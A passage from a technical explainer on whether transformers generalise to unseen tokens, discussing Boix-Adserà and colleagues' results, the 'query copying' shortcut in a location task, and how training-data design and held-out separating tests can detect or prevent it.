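A model may learn to repeat each token separately instead of learning one rule that works for any token. In the gradient calculation for the location task, the update to each query token's column in the direct-path table is proportional to how often that token occurs as the query, so a token that never does gets no update. If the table starts at zero, the model favors no answer for a new query token.

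Real models build the table from shared embeddings, so learning about one token can affect others. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) analysed whether this is enough for a model to predict unseen tokens correctly. In their simplest task, the correct answer is the single input token, so the agreement rate is 100 per cent. They prove that as the embedding dimension grows, the very start of training stops improving predictions for unseen tokens, even though the training loss falls.

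Each training token strengthens copying along the direction of its own embedding. In a space with many dimensions, the embedding of a new token is almost perpendicular to all of these directions. A rough calculation with random vectors of length 1 shows how much carries over. For $n$ training tokens in $d$ dimensions, the first update raises a new token's own score by about

$$\frac{n/d}{1+n/d}$$

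of what a training token gains. With 20 tokens in 1,000 dimensions this is 2 per cent, and with 1,000 tokens in 64 dimensions it is 94 per cent. A model trained on many tokens may therefore copy new ones quite well.

The theorem also covers only a network of attention heads. It leaves out the direct path, which can slightly favour repeating any token, even one that never occurs in training.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues propose adding a trainable multiple of the identity matrix, $bI$, to the product of each head's value and output matrices. A head can then pass on whatever it reads by increasing a single number, which removes the theorem's obstacle. A second term, $aI$, added to the product of the key and query matrices, makes it easier to attend to identical tokens. On several tasks with abstract symbols, these changes reduced the training data needed by about a factor of ten. In GPT-2 they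 add only 288 parameters, and they lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.83 to 16.40 on a set of Wikipedia articles.

But the same changes could make query copying easier. A head with large values of $a$ and $b$ would act as a duplicate-token head, and neither term supplies the record of the previous token that an induction head needs. This is an inference from the construction, and the experiments did not test it.

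Comparing new tokens seems easier for a transformer than outputting them. For tasks with a numerical answer, such as deciding whether two symbols are the same, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a wide transformer can generalise to unseen symbols if the training data contain enough different ones. A test of search should therefore pair an unseen query token with a familiar successor. For example, if the sequence is C X F B D, the query token is X, and only X is new, a searching model has to recognise X but output the familiar F. If F were also new, the model might find the match and still fail to output F.

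Theorists have also extended the length-generalisation guarantees to new tokens. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C\*-RASP, a variant that covers training on a growing vocabulary, again for an idealised learner.

### A lower agreement rate

Changing the agreement rate reveals copying most directly. Suppose a model copies the query on a share $c$ of separating inputs and searches correctly on the rest. On test data with agreement rate $a$, its accuracy is

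$$1 - c\,(1-a)$$

In the location task with eight values, replacing the single swap with a full random shuffle lowers the agreement rate from 75 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

| Share of separating inputs on which the model copies | Accuracy with one swap | Accuracy with a full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 56% |
| 100% | 75% | 12.5% |

A pure copying model scores 62.5 points lower on fully shuffled lists, although the length, the tokens and the question are the same. These lists also look unlike the training data, so some of a real model's drop could have other causes. As in the earlier tests, the pattern of errors helps distinguish copying from those causes.

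### Changing the training data

Using the same shuffle in training can serve as a remedy. No published experiment appears to compare remedies for query copying, but we can calculate which shortcuts would still work under each one. The table gives the accuracy of three rules on lists of eight values. The last rule, mentioned earlier in connection with the input edits, outputs the value at the position that the query token names.

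| Training data | Copy the query | Best guess from the query alone | Read the position the query names |
|---|---|---|---|
| one swap | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| one swap, with a swapped value as the query in 7/8 of examples | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| one swap, with letters for locations | 0% | 75% | 100%, after translation into a letter |
| full shuffle | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| full shuffle, with no query in its own place | 0% | 14% | 14% |

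Balanced sampling, shown in the second row, chooses separating inputs more often. If the factor $1-a$ from the discussion of training applies here, balanced sampling would raise the signal for search from 25 to 87.5 per cent of its full strength. But it adds no new kinds of list, so the rule in the last column still works perfectly.

Using separate alphabets for tokens and locations prevents copying, but a model can still score 75 per cent by using the fixed pairing of values and letters. This shortcut is harder to detect because the model's output no longer equals the query, so the tester has to look for the pairing instead. Combining separate alphabets with a full shuffle avoids both problems.

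Ruling out the query token as an answer brings the accuracy of copying to zero, but it also lets the model exclude one of the eight answers without looking at the list, which raises the accuracy of guessing from 12.5 to 14 per cent. More seriously, the model may learn to lower the query token's score in general, as the small models trained on repeated blocks of letters did, and then do badly when the query token is the answer. Leaving the agreement rate at chance avoids this.

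Two changes to training discussed earlier, more varied gaps and HAPAX, don't address query copying.

### Held-out separating tests

Whatever the training data, the designer needs separating inputs that the model has never seen. One swap among eight values gives only 28 possible lists and 224 combinations of list and query, of which 56 are separating. A model could memorise all of them and appear to search. A full shuffle gives 40,320 lists and 322,560 combinations, so the designer can easily keep many separating inputs out of training.

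The held-out inputs must also distinguish search from the other rules. A model that reads the position named by the query gives a different answer from search on three quarters of queries after a full shuffle, but on none after a single swap.

The other three changes need separating inputs too. To test search at greater lengths, the designer can train on full shuffles of varying length, then test on longer ones, asking only about values that aren't in their own place. The longer lists should use values and locations that the model has already learned to output, which is possible if the training lists are random selections from a larger set. Otherwise the model could fail either because it can't search a longer list or because it can't produce a new token.
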